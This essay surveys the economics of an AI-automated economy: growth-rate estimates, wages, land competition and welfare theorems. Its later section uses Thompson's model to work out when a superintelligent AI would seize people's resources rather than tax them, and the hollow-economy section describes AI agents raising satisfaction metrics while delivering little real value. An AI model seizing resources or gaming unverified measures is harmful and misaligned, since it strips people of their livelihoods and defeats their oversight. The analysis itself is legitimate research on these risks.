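McAllester opens his paper with Adam Smith's remark that consumption is the only purpose of production. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production* traces the remark to *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith was attacking mercantilism, which protected a country's producers at the expense of its consumers and, he complained, treated production as the goal. His maxim is therefore a standard for judging an economy, and he knew that economies could fail to meet it.

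Some economists also treat it as a description of how people behave. *Consumption Is Indeed* (2023), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, allows that people can enjoy work for its own sake but argues that they work and trade because they want to consume.

Marx, in *Capital Volume I*, thought this was true of only some transactions. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes wants the clothes, and stops once he has them. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 wants more money than he started with. He has no natural place to stop, because £110 is a limited sum, as £100 was, and he has just as much reason to increase it. Marx calls the merchant's circulation of money "an end in itself". In *Capital Volume II* he describes the expansion of value as the driving motive of every circuit of capital, including manufacturing.

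Marx exaggerates if his claim is about every owner, since many investors are saving for retirement or for their children and eventually spend the money. But Smith and Marx can both be right about the cotton. The merchant's pursuit of money serves consumers because he makes his £10 only if somebody further down the supply chain wants a shirt.

Alexander's steelmaker and robot maker sell to each other, so their trade could expand without a final consumer. The argument on Cafe Hayek does not cover this case, because it rests on what people want, and a fund instructed to reinvest everything consumes nothing. If every owner followed that rule, the economy would approach the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth possible when all output goes back into production, and people would have nothing to consume. Even a few such owners could matter if patient investors gradually came to hold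 most of the wealth.

### The hollow economy

People could also lose out even if AI systems owned nothing and every firm tried to please its customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls its bad case, a boom that leaves less for people, a "Hollow Economy". It happens because the cost of using AI falls faster than the cost of checking its work. For example, an AI tutor might raise students' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers, and nobody would notice for years that they had learned little. The paper calls this "counterfeit utility" because it looks like a useful service and uses up real resources.

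Waste is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work that AI agents do, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents' aims match people's, from 0 to 1. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can verify half of it, and *τ* is 0.8, the waste is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 100 units. If the amount of work doubles and people can verify only a quarter of it, the waste rises to 300 units. Much of this extra waste would appear as growth in gross domestic product, the usual measure of output.

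The first welfare theorem fails here because buyers cannot see what the AI is doing, and because firms don't pay for all the harm their AI agents cause. A firm that is fully liable for its agents' mistakes has a good reason to check them. As its liability falls towards zero, so does its reason to pay for checking beyond the minimum.

The paper does not estimate how large the waste would be. One precedent it cites is Zillow's home-buying business, which failed in 2021 after a pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. The case shows an automated system can do well on its own measures while losses build up. But Zillow bore losses itself, so it had a reason to stop. The hollow economy requires failures that mostly harm others or stay hidden until it is too late.

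Whether the agents' use of resources counts as waste also depends on an ethical choice. The paper defines total welfare as human utility plus *λ* times the utility of what the agents consume. The agents are parasites if *λ* is 0 and humanity's successors if *λ* is 1, in which case an economy that provided only for them could count as a success. A market allocates resources whether or not anyone has made this choice. An AI system that could spend money would influence the allocation even if it felt nothing, while one that could suffer but had no money would have no influence.

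### Wants and welfare

Negishi's utilities describe what people choose. They measure welfare only under the separate assumption that people choose what is good for them. *A market is a neural network* argues that markets are very good at discovering what people will pay for, including food, clothing, tobacco and endless video feeds. For most of the past few centuries, this improved people's lives because so many basic needs were unmet. The essay warns that as those needs are satisfied, the most profitable wants left to discover may be compulsions.

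An automated economy could make this problem worse, because the same systems that meet people's wants could also shape them. Perrier argues that people benefit less from satisfying a desire someone else induced than from satisfying one they formed freely. If a company spends $1 persuading people to want something and $1 supplying it, a model with fixed preferences includes the customers' satisfaction but not the persuasion that created the want.

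People's choices are still evidence about their welfare. A person usually knows more about her own life than a regulator does, and a regulator who overrules her may be mistaken or serving someone else's interests. The evidence is weaker when the seller understands the buyer's impulses better than the buyer does.

### Changing the outcome

If the only problem is that some people have too little money, economists' standard answer is to redistribute wealth and then let people trade. Under the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome this way, provided that preferences and technology meet certain mathematical conditions. In the land example, a transfer that raised people's share of wealth from 10 to 50 percent would give them 10 units of goods and half the land, if output stayed at 20 units.

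That "if" matters, because real taxes can discourage saving and investment. Perrier's second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026) sets out further difficulties for an economy that includes superintelligent agents. It lists seven conditions for the usual proof to work:

- The set of possible outcomes must have a suitable shape, so that a single set of prices can support the chosen one.
- Institutions must have a stable rule for who counts.
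- The law must protect any right that no amount of goods could replace.
- If an AI system's preferences vary with context, there must be a stable rule for which of them count.
- Nobody may manipulate people's preferences between the transfer and the trading.
- Prices or rules must cover AI systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves.
- Institutions must be able to check that the outcome is the one they intended.

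To illustrate the fifth condition, suppose a government gives every household a grant, and before anyone spends it, an AI system persuades people to want something they would have refused the day before. The households still have the money, but the outcome is no longer the one the government chose. Any payment per head also has the problem that an AI system could multiply the number of recipients by copying itself.

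These conditions are necessary for one method of proof, and Perrier does not rule out others. A government could also do a lot of good without reaching a perfectly efficient outcome. Taxing AI companies to pay people an income would raise people's weight in the market even if several of the conditions failed. The harder problem is political, because someone has to be able and willing to collect the tax.

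O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want to change the economy's goal as well as its distribution. They belong to the post-growth school, which opposes pursuing economic growth as a goal in wealthy countries. They argue that AI built in an economy that pursues endless growth is unlikely to serve human well-being or protect the environment. They propose satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any measure to the extreme. Everyone would have enough food, health care and education, while the economy stayed within environmental limits.

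Market economists often reply that prices should be corrected. A column in the Taipei Times (2023) recommends charging for every harmful externality and subsidising the beneficial ones. Growth would then continue in the activities that do less harm. Its example is the US Inflation Reduction Act, which put a direct price on methane emissions from oil and gas operations.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests, since O'Neill and colleagues also support taxes on environmental damage. They would add caps on energy and materials, because cheaper and more efficient production often increases total use. A cap limits that total directly, whereas a tax has to be high enough to work. In an AI-run economy, a cap on the land or energy available to machines would protect people even if the machines could outbid them.

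The claim that growth is the economy's goal is less convincing. Neither a firm's present value nor Negishi's weighted sum includes growth as a goal, although firms that reinvest may come to dominate. O'Neill and colleagues object more convincingly that markets respond to ability to pay and to wants shaped by advertising. Pricing pollution correctly would solve neither problem.

One proposal is that advanced AI might eventually make it possible to allocate goods by need instead of by price, with citizens voting on the options. Kantorovich's result suggests that replacing the market with a planner would not be enough, because a planner that valued goods at the prices people pay would produce much the same plan as competing firms. To do better, the planner would need a different objective, and people would have to agree on what they need and keep the power to correct its mistakes.

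## How fast an automated economy could grow

Negishi's and McAllester's mathematics describes what an economy produces, but not how fast it grows. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow with a given set of production methods. Human-run economies stay far below this limit, called the von Neumann growth rate, partly because they cannot build workers the way they build machines. An AI-run economy might come much closer to it.

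### The von Neumann model

The model starts with a list of production methods, each of which turns certain goods into others. All output goes back into production. The problem is to find the mix of methods that makes every good grow at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which ten wear out each year. Each machine in the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the workshop uses 4 tonnes a year to build one new machine. With 50 machines in each place, the steelworks makes 200 tonnes and the workshop builds 50 machines. Ten of these replace the worn-out ones, so the economy grows by 40 percent. With 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in the workshop, it grows by only 10 percent and unused steel piles up. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the workshop, it also grows by 10 percent, because there is only enough steel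 for 20 of the workshop's machines. The von Neumann rate for this economy is 40 percent, which requires an even split.

While people do the work, their food and housing are inputs, like fuel. Once machines do all the work, human consumption is output that the economy does not reinvest. If households took 20 of the 40 additional machines each year for their own use, for example as cars, growth would fall to 20 percent.

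For an economy with hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *Ax* is what industries use up in making other goods, and *Dx* replaces worn-out capital. *gBx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*, and *c* is household consumption. The von Neumann rate is the *g* that balances the equation when *c* is zero and every industry has positive output.

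### An estimate from US industry data

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) solved this equation for the United States. He used government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and data on each sector's buildings and equipment. He assumed that machines can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they are today.

The table gives his results for "emergency" utilisation, in which every plant runs around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation. Each row adds one more cost to those above it. The rates compound continuously, so at 0.59 a year the economy would be 80 percent larger after twelve months.

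| Added to the estimate | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Building and delivery lags | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Household consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots make little difference because they cost little compared with the value of the work they do. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power, the rate in the second row would be 0.46.

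The computing estimate is less secure than this test suggests. Binder assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. He bases this on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing power as he assumes, a server would replace about one worker.

Delays slow growth because capital tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing. The table uses an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If the waits were six months for equipment and two years for buildings, and the extra mining costs were left out, growth would be 0.46.

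The US economy could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it produces too little construction and machinery. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, and argue that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

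Today's methods may also be a poor guide to what an automated economy would use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder calculates that the US economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms bought more machinery to save on workers. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment was expensive to run when wages were high, but it would be cheap to run if robots did the work. Choosing methods to suit cheap machine labour raises his estimate of the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is more speculative because it assumes factories could respond to a fall in labour costs far larger than any economists have studied.

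All these figures assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

### How much people would consume

The last row of the table depends on how much people would rather enjoy now than reinvest. Binder uses a standard rule from the economics of saving:

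growth rate = (return on capital − impatience) / aversion to uneven consumption.

The return is the von Neumann rate, 0.59 a year, because that is how fast capital can reproduce itself. Impatience is the rate at which people discount later enjoyment, perhaps because they fear a catastrophe will come first. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The higher it is, the more of their future wealth people want to spend today.

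With an impatience of 0.10 and an aversion of 1.5, the rule gives a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10) / 1.5, which is 0.32 or 0.33 depending on rounding. The same values reproduce Binder's results at the other levels of utilisation, including 0.23 when plants run as they do now. At a growth rate of 0.32, people reinvest about 54 percent of net output and consume the rest.

That saving rate is high by present standards. Binder says that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If owners reinvested only a tenth of net output, an automated economy would grow about 6 percent a year and take nearly 12 years to double. He expects people to save more once robots end the worker shortage that makes additional factories pointless. This is plausible, but nobody has observed how much a country saves when capital earns 59 percent a year.

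Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the same rule to a simpler economy with one kind of capital. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2 percent. In two other scenarios, machines take over all tasks, within 20 years in one and within five in the other, and growth then settles at 18 percent in both cases.

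In Korinek and Suh's model, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and loses 0.1 to wear, so its return is 0.40. With an impatience of 0.04 and an aversion of 2, growth is (0.40 − 0.04) / 2, or 18 percent a year. With Binder's return of 0.59, the same calculation gives about 28 percent. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from the productivity of capital, which Korinek and Suh set for illustration and Binder estimated from industry data.

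### Two economies that save different amounts

Governments and firms that worry about falling behind might save more than the rule suggests. Binder imagines two countries of equal size, both able to grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first is *e*^0.8, or 2.2, times as large as the second. If nothing changed, the first country would hold 99 percent of their combined capital after about 11.5 years.

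By then the slower country would be 99 times its original size, and its people would have consumed half of its net output throughout. The faster country would have consumed nothing and grown to about 9,800 times its original size, but Binder's figures suggest that oil reserves would be largely gone after a fourfold expansion. The calculation is a reasonable guide to the first few years, but the 99 percent figure mainly illustrates how compounding works. As with the two farms, the slower country need not suffer unless both need the same land and energy.

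The gap would be wide even if the automated economy's owners consumed freely. If the automated economy began at a hundredth of the size of a human-run economy and grew at 0.32 a year, while the human-run economy grew at 0.02, it would catch up in about 15 years.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The RAND simulation mentioned earlier, in Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), gives much lower figures. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI systems also work and do research on their own. Both start in 2025 with the same capital, population and technology. Sytsma ran the model to 2045 a thousand times, drawing different values for the uncertain inputs each time.

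Tool World grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year and Agent World by 5.8 percent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 Agent World's output was about 3.6 times Tool World's on average, but a few extreme runs pull that figure up. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large.

Tool World finished slightly ahead in about 2 percent of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was so scarce that there were too few agents to make much difference. Sytsma describes several of the ranges behind the 2 percent figure as highly speculative or pure speculation, so it is not a probability.

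Binder's growth rate of 0.32 is more than five times Agent World's average, even though both studies assume that AI can replace workers. One reason is that Binder calculates the growth rate of an economy that is already automated and making the right mix of goods. Sytsma starts with the 2025 economy and averages growth over the next 20 years, and in most runs Agent World takes 10 to 15 of those years to start pulling away.

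The two studies also assume very different saving rates. In RAND's model, people invest 20 to 30 percent of output, including replacement of worn-out capital, and spend 0.3 to 10 percent of output on computing hardware. If Binder's economy reinvested a quarter of its net output, it would grow at about 0.15 a year. The difference in saving therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap.

The rest depends largely on how many workers a given amount of computing power can replace. Binder uses a single central estimate, plus a test at ten times the cost. Sytsma varies the number of agents per unit of computing power by a factor of 1,000, and this number affects the results more than anything else.

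Agent World sometimes grows as fast as Binder's economy. When AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, it grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. When they make up less than a quarter, it grows only marginally faster. The model assumes that AI agents can do any job a person can, so a shortage of human workers never limits output. Economists who expect slower growth think some essential tasks will depend on people for decades.

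### Tasks that stay human

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) compares production to a chain with weak links. Every task is essential, so even if machines did all but one infinitely well, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence is the history of US business since 1950. At any given task, machines' productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Yet if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

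If automation continues at its past pace, the model's growth rate reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Binder replies that an economy could still grow a lot if only a few tasks needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that they can all learn the job, which would be true of loading lorries but not of surgery.

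*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general version of this limit, for research. With unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

*L*(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

*L* is the number of human researchers, *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do 95 percent of tasks and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions (*σ* = 0), the ceiling is 20 times what people could achieve alone, the same as Binder's figure. Raising *σ* to 0.5 raises the ceiling to 400 times.

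Tasks that still need humans therefore limit an automated economy's eventual size more than its initial growth. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would expand 20-fold in about five years and then stall, unless machines had taken over some of those tasks by then. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth stays low because the limit on the economy's size rises slowly.

Several replies concern how fast growth would rise. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. He would also add digital workers to the model, since their numbers can grow with investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that its model economy always automates fully eventually when tasks are poor substitutes for one another,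 but the proof does not show how long this takes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The two camps' forecasts differ, but both make rapid growth depend on how much work is automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that Jones's fastest scenario reaches only 13 percent growth by 2040, and forecasts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner. Binder argues that the usual forecast of slow growth "is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". He accepts that the prediction may be right, but calls it a claim about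 technology rather than economics.

This is largely correct, though the two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti count everything people buy. A country could double its production of steel and drones every year while its GDP grew much more slowly, because childcare and live music still took human time and made up a growing share of spending. For military strength, the output of steel and drones would matter more than GDP.

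Bottlenecks also protect workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough tasks remain that only people can do, but they collapse once machines can do everything. Reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing, though the economy would produce somewhat less.

### Research, energy and land

Another objection is that discoveries are becoming harder to make. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites an estimate that the productivity of US research halves every 13 years. This does not lower Binder's figures, because his economy grows by copying existing machines, without research. But it could delay the AI he takes as given, and it applies directly to forecasts in which growth keeps accelerating.

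According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research can keep accelerating only if AI becomes able to do more of the research and each AI researcher becomes cheaper to run. If costs fall but abilities don't improve, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Improving abilities without cutting costs isn't enough either, because the population of AI researchers then grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

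Energy is a more serious problem for Binder's own estimate. Metals are plentiful enough that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, but there is not enough oil, and burning coal on the necessary scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder allows for this by doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, which gives the 0.70 in the table. But his model of an all-electric economy, before accounting for building lags, gives 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, which would not last the night.

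The return of 0.59 therefore looks too high for an economy that no longer uses fossil fuels. A return of 0.45 would give growth of about 0.23 a year after household consumption, or a doubling every three years. That is still roughly ten times as fast as rich countries grow now.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that models of explosive growth are very sensitive to their assumptions, because growth eventually fades if doubling the capital stock even slightly less than doubles output. Korinek and Suh also find that growth fades when they add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals.

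Growth fades sooner the more important that input is. Suppose land earns 10 percent of all income and capital earns the rest. Each doubling of capital then lowers its return by about 7 percent. With Korinek and Suh's figures, growth stops when the return before wear has fallen from 0.50 to 0.14, which takes about 18 doublings. If land earned 30 percent, it would take about six. A fixed input could therefore allow enormous growth or very little, and today's land prices are a poor guide to how much land machines would need.

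Governments could also block an industrial explosion. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because a country that banned the robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them, and "someone would say yes". His industry data cannot test this political forecast. An agreement among the few countries able to make advanced chips might hold for years, particularly if their governments feared losing control of the machines more than they feared each other.

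## Whether a slower human economy could survive alongside it

If governments reach no such agreement, and an automated economy grows at 32 percent a year beside human-run neighbours growing at 2 percent, the neighbours will soon produce only a tiny share of world output. As with the two farms, their people need not become poorer unless the larger economy outbids them for something they need, or takes it.

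### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists' usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in a day a person can grow 10 kilograms of grain or make 2 machine parts, while a robot can grow 100 kilograms or make 100 parts. The person gives up 5 kilograms of grain for each part she makes, while the robot's owner gives up only 1.

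The person and the robot's owner agree to trade at 2 kilograms of grain per part. The person spends the day growing grain, keeps 6 kilograms and swaps the other 4 for 2 parts. Making those parts herself would have taken all day and left her with no grain. The robot's owner receives 4 kilograms of grain for 2 parts, which the robot made in the time it would have needed to grow 2 kilograms.

If robots far outnumber people, competition among their owners pushes the price towards 1 kilogram per part, and the person gets 4 parts for the same grain, so the smaller partner has an advantage here. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that any particular job stays with people. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that only one side has to specialise. A large enough AI economy makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which people trade.

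The gain is also measured against what the person could produce alone. Without a field she could grow nothing, so any wage above zero would be an improvement. But a robot-run farm would pay her no more than her work saves. If a robot costs the equivalent of 20 kilograms of grain a day and she grows a tenth as much, the farm would pay her at most 2 kilograms. If she needs 3 to live, she still goes hungry, even though both sides gain from the job. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett likewise argues that people may always be able to find work, but the pay may not buy enough food.

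In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to copy her skills. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his automated economy their absence would have no noticeable effect.

### The exit argument

If people kept their land, energy and tools, they could trade only among themselves and live as they did before AI.

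Restrepo turns this into a proof that AI cannot lower the average wage. Suppose workers earned 8 units each before AI, and a representative group of 1,000 now earn 7 each in the automated economy. If they moved to a "no-AGI zone" and returned to the old methods, they would produce 8,000 units. In a competitive market a worker's wage equals what her work adds to output, so their departure would reduce the automated economy's output by 7,000, and total output would rise by 1,000. But a competitive market already maximises output, so no such move can raise it. The average wage must therefore be at least 8.

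The proof assumes constant returns to scale, so a small zone produces as much per person as the old economy did. A village that left would struggle to make antibiotics or spare parts for a power station, so a real zone might need millions of people. The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for anything else.

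Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion by accounting. Total wages are the output left after firms pay for materials and capital. Suppose better technology raises output while the interest rate and the price of machines stay the same. Each machine then earns its owner no more than before, so the gain goes to labour, the only input nobody can make more of. With many kinds of goods and workers, the average wage rises as long as machines and buildings do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Some workers may lose, but at least one group of workers always gains.

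This result applies better to AI used as a tool than to an AI-run economy. Caselli and Manning note that if firms could build robots identical to people, labour would no longer be in fixed supply. Wages and all prices in their model would then fall to zero, though the model does not cover the transition. They also say that if robots needed a rare mineral, the mineral's owners, rather than workers, might collect the gains.

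### Workers who do not own their tools

The assumption of a steady interest rate is also doubtful. Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, had found the same basic result by 1965, and Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out his version. If one unit of a good takes *a* days of work and *b* units of capital, then

*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1,

where *w* is the daily wage and *r* is the interest rate. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10 percent. The wage is then 0.90. A new method needs less work (0.40) and more capital (0.55). If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, the wage rises to 0.99. If the demand for capital pushes the rate up to 25 percent, the wage falls to 0.78.

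Binder's estimate that capital in an automated economy would earn 59 percent a year is a reason to expect new technology to raise interest rates. Savers in a human-run country would want to invest abroad, and firms at home would have to offer similar returns to keep their equipment. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why new technology would raise interest rates, but they compare economies that are not growing.

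Trammell and Korinek show how this can lower wages even when land is unlimited. In their example, robots work alone in one sector and people work with equipment in another. When robots become more productive, investors move capital from the equipment into robots until both earn the same return. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector and nothing else changes, making robots four times as productive halves wages.

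Workers who own their equipment can avoid this by keeping it. Those who depend on someone else's equipment are protected only if their government stops capital from leaving the country, which would cost savers the higher returns.

### Competing for land

Exit fails more directly when both economies want the same land. Suppose a worker grows 10 units of food a year on one hectare, pays 2 in rent, and needs 5 to live. If an AI firm offers the landlord 6 in rent, perhaps to use the hectare as a site for computers, the worker must match the offer to keep the field. That leaves her with 4, which is less than she needs.

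| Food per year | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who rents the hectare | 8 | 4 |
| Landlord | 2 | 6 |
| Worker who owns her hectare | 10 | 10 |

The worker who owns her hectare is safe, because she can ignore the offer and go on farming, or let the land for 6 and live without working. The tenant can no longer feed herself, although she has done nothing differently. Restrepo argues that even when land is scarce, AI cannot reduce the sum of people's wages and rents, and here that sum is 10 both before and after. This helps the tenant only if people own the land and the landlord shares the rent with her.

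Barnett applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Developers may be able to add AI systems to the workforce much faster than anyone can build railways or factories. Even if buildings and equipment keep up, the supply of land does not. In a human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting shortage of labour pushes wages back up. If AI can replace people, wages can fall below subsistence, to the cost of powering a machine that does the same work.

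How far wages fall depends on land's share of income. In Barnett's equation, multiplying both the workforce and its equipment by *N* multiplies wages by *N*^(−*c*), where *c* is that share. If land's share is 5 percent, a thousandfold expansion lowers wages by 29 percent. If it is 30 percent, they fall by 87 percent. Better technology could offset the fall, but it would have to raise productivity by about 40 percent in the first case and eightfold in the second.

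Trammell and Korinek estimate that all natural resources together now earn less than 5 percent of income, and they do not expect shortages to stop growth in the foreseeable future. They are less optimistic about wages. If robots can fully replace people and land is fixed, wages stagnate in the long run, even when technology improves human and machine work equally. This happens because investors keep adding robots until the return falls to what savers will accept. If technology improves only the machines, wages fall.

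Barnett thinks that innovation may keep wages up for many years but cannot do so forever. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These guesses do not come from the equation, and the argument about physical limits is little help in predicting wages over the next 20 years.

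People with low wages could still afford food if they had other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. How many people would receive enough depends on how ownership is distributed.

### Could cheap food reverse the result?

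An AI economy might also make food much cheaper. Suppose food costs $1 a unit at first, so the AI firm offers $6 for the hectare and the tenant is left with $4. Another firm then farms similar land with machines that cost $4 a year and produce 40 units. Including the $6 rent, each unit costs 25 cents to produce. No tenant can make a living selling food at that price. But if the tenant can still earn $4 another way, such as by caring for an elderly landlord, she can buy 16 units of food, twice what she had at the start.

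Whether this saves her depends on the rent. If other uses of land push it up to $28, food costs 80 cents and her $4 wage buys exactly the 5 units she needs. At $36, food costs $1 again and she goes hungry, even though yields have quadrupled. Cheap food therefore protects her only if farming improves faster than the demand for land grows and she still earns $4.

The 2019 paper *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* uses this possibility to dispute Bostrom's suggestion that even a minute share of an astronomical output would be a fortune. It argues that growth might be concentrated in virtual goods while food remained scarce, in which case a tiny share of the world's income would buy very little food. As a precedent, it cites the role of biofuels in recent famines, where drivers' demand for fuel competed with poor people's demand for food.

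### Taking instead of trading

All these arguments depend on people being able to keep what they own. Military power rests partly on output, so a growth gap can put their ownership at risk. Take two economies of equal size, growing at rates of 0.32 and 0.02, each spending 3 percent of output on its armed forces. After five years, the slower one would need to spend 13 percent to match its rival. After ten years it would need 60 percent, and before the end of the twelfth year even its whole output would not be enough.

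A weaker country doesn't have to match its rival to deter it. A few nuclear weapons that could survive an attack might be enough, however large its rival's economy is. But the richer country could spend more on finding those weapons or shooting them down, so the protection might not last.

A strong neighbour may also gain more from restraint than from plunder. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that this could be true even of a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. He imagines an AI that needs zinc, which people own. He then changes the assumptions step by step to make the people's position weaker.

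At first, people can punish theft, for example by limiting the AI's electricity. The threat is credible if carrying it out would hurt them less than accepting the theft. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes too much, people move production to a rival's territory, so it does better to take a little each year.

Thompson next considers an AI without rivals. It can still seize everything, but people who expect to lose whatever they make will produce less. Suppose seizure brings in 10 units of zinc this year and 1 in each later year, while a tax brings in 4 every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's zinc at at least (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or about 67 percent, of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, since software has no natural lifespan.

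In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. He warns that training AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest as a safety measure, could therefore backfire.

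Rapid growth gives the AI less reason to be patient. Suppose it wants as much capital as possible in the long run and can turn zinc into machines. At Binder's return of 0.59 a year, a unit seized today grows to 1.8 units by next year. A unit seized next year is therefore worth only 55 percent as much as one seized today. This is below the 67 percent threshold, so the AI would seize everything even if it expected to run forever. At a return of 5 percent, it would choose the tax.

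Thompson's model also omits the case where an AI could make better use of people's land than they do. Suppose that clearing the site and building machines costs 50 units, and the machines then yield 20 a year. That is 16 more than the AI would collect in tax, so it would recover the cost in just over three years. Only a patient AI would wait that long. Patience therefore protects people only while the AI gains more from what they produce than it could from the land and energy they use.

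Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing people make, people might pay it to limit the harm it does. It is hard to see what they could offer it or how they would enforce the agreement. His argument is more convincing for a period when AI still depends on human work and people can still cut off its power.

An economy can also lose resources without open theft, as in the hollow economy described in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Suppose output is 100, upkeep takes 10 and AI agents use 20, leaving 70 for people and new capital. If output rises to 150 while upkeep takes 15 and the agents use 80, only 55 is left, even though measured output has grown by half. Part of that growth comes from activities such as high-frequency trading and automated lawsuits. A country that opened its markets and courts to such agents could lose resources this way without a border dispute.

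### What a human-run country could do

A government might start by limiting imports from the AI economy. This would protect some jobs but could hurt the people most at risk. In the food example, a ban on machine-grown food would raise the price from 25 cents to $1, and the worker who has $4 could no longer feed herself.

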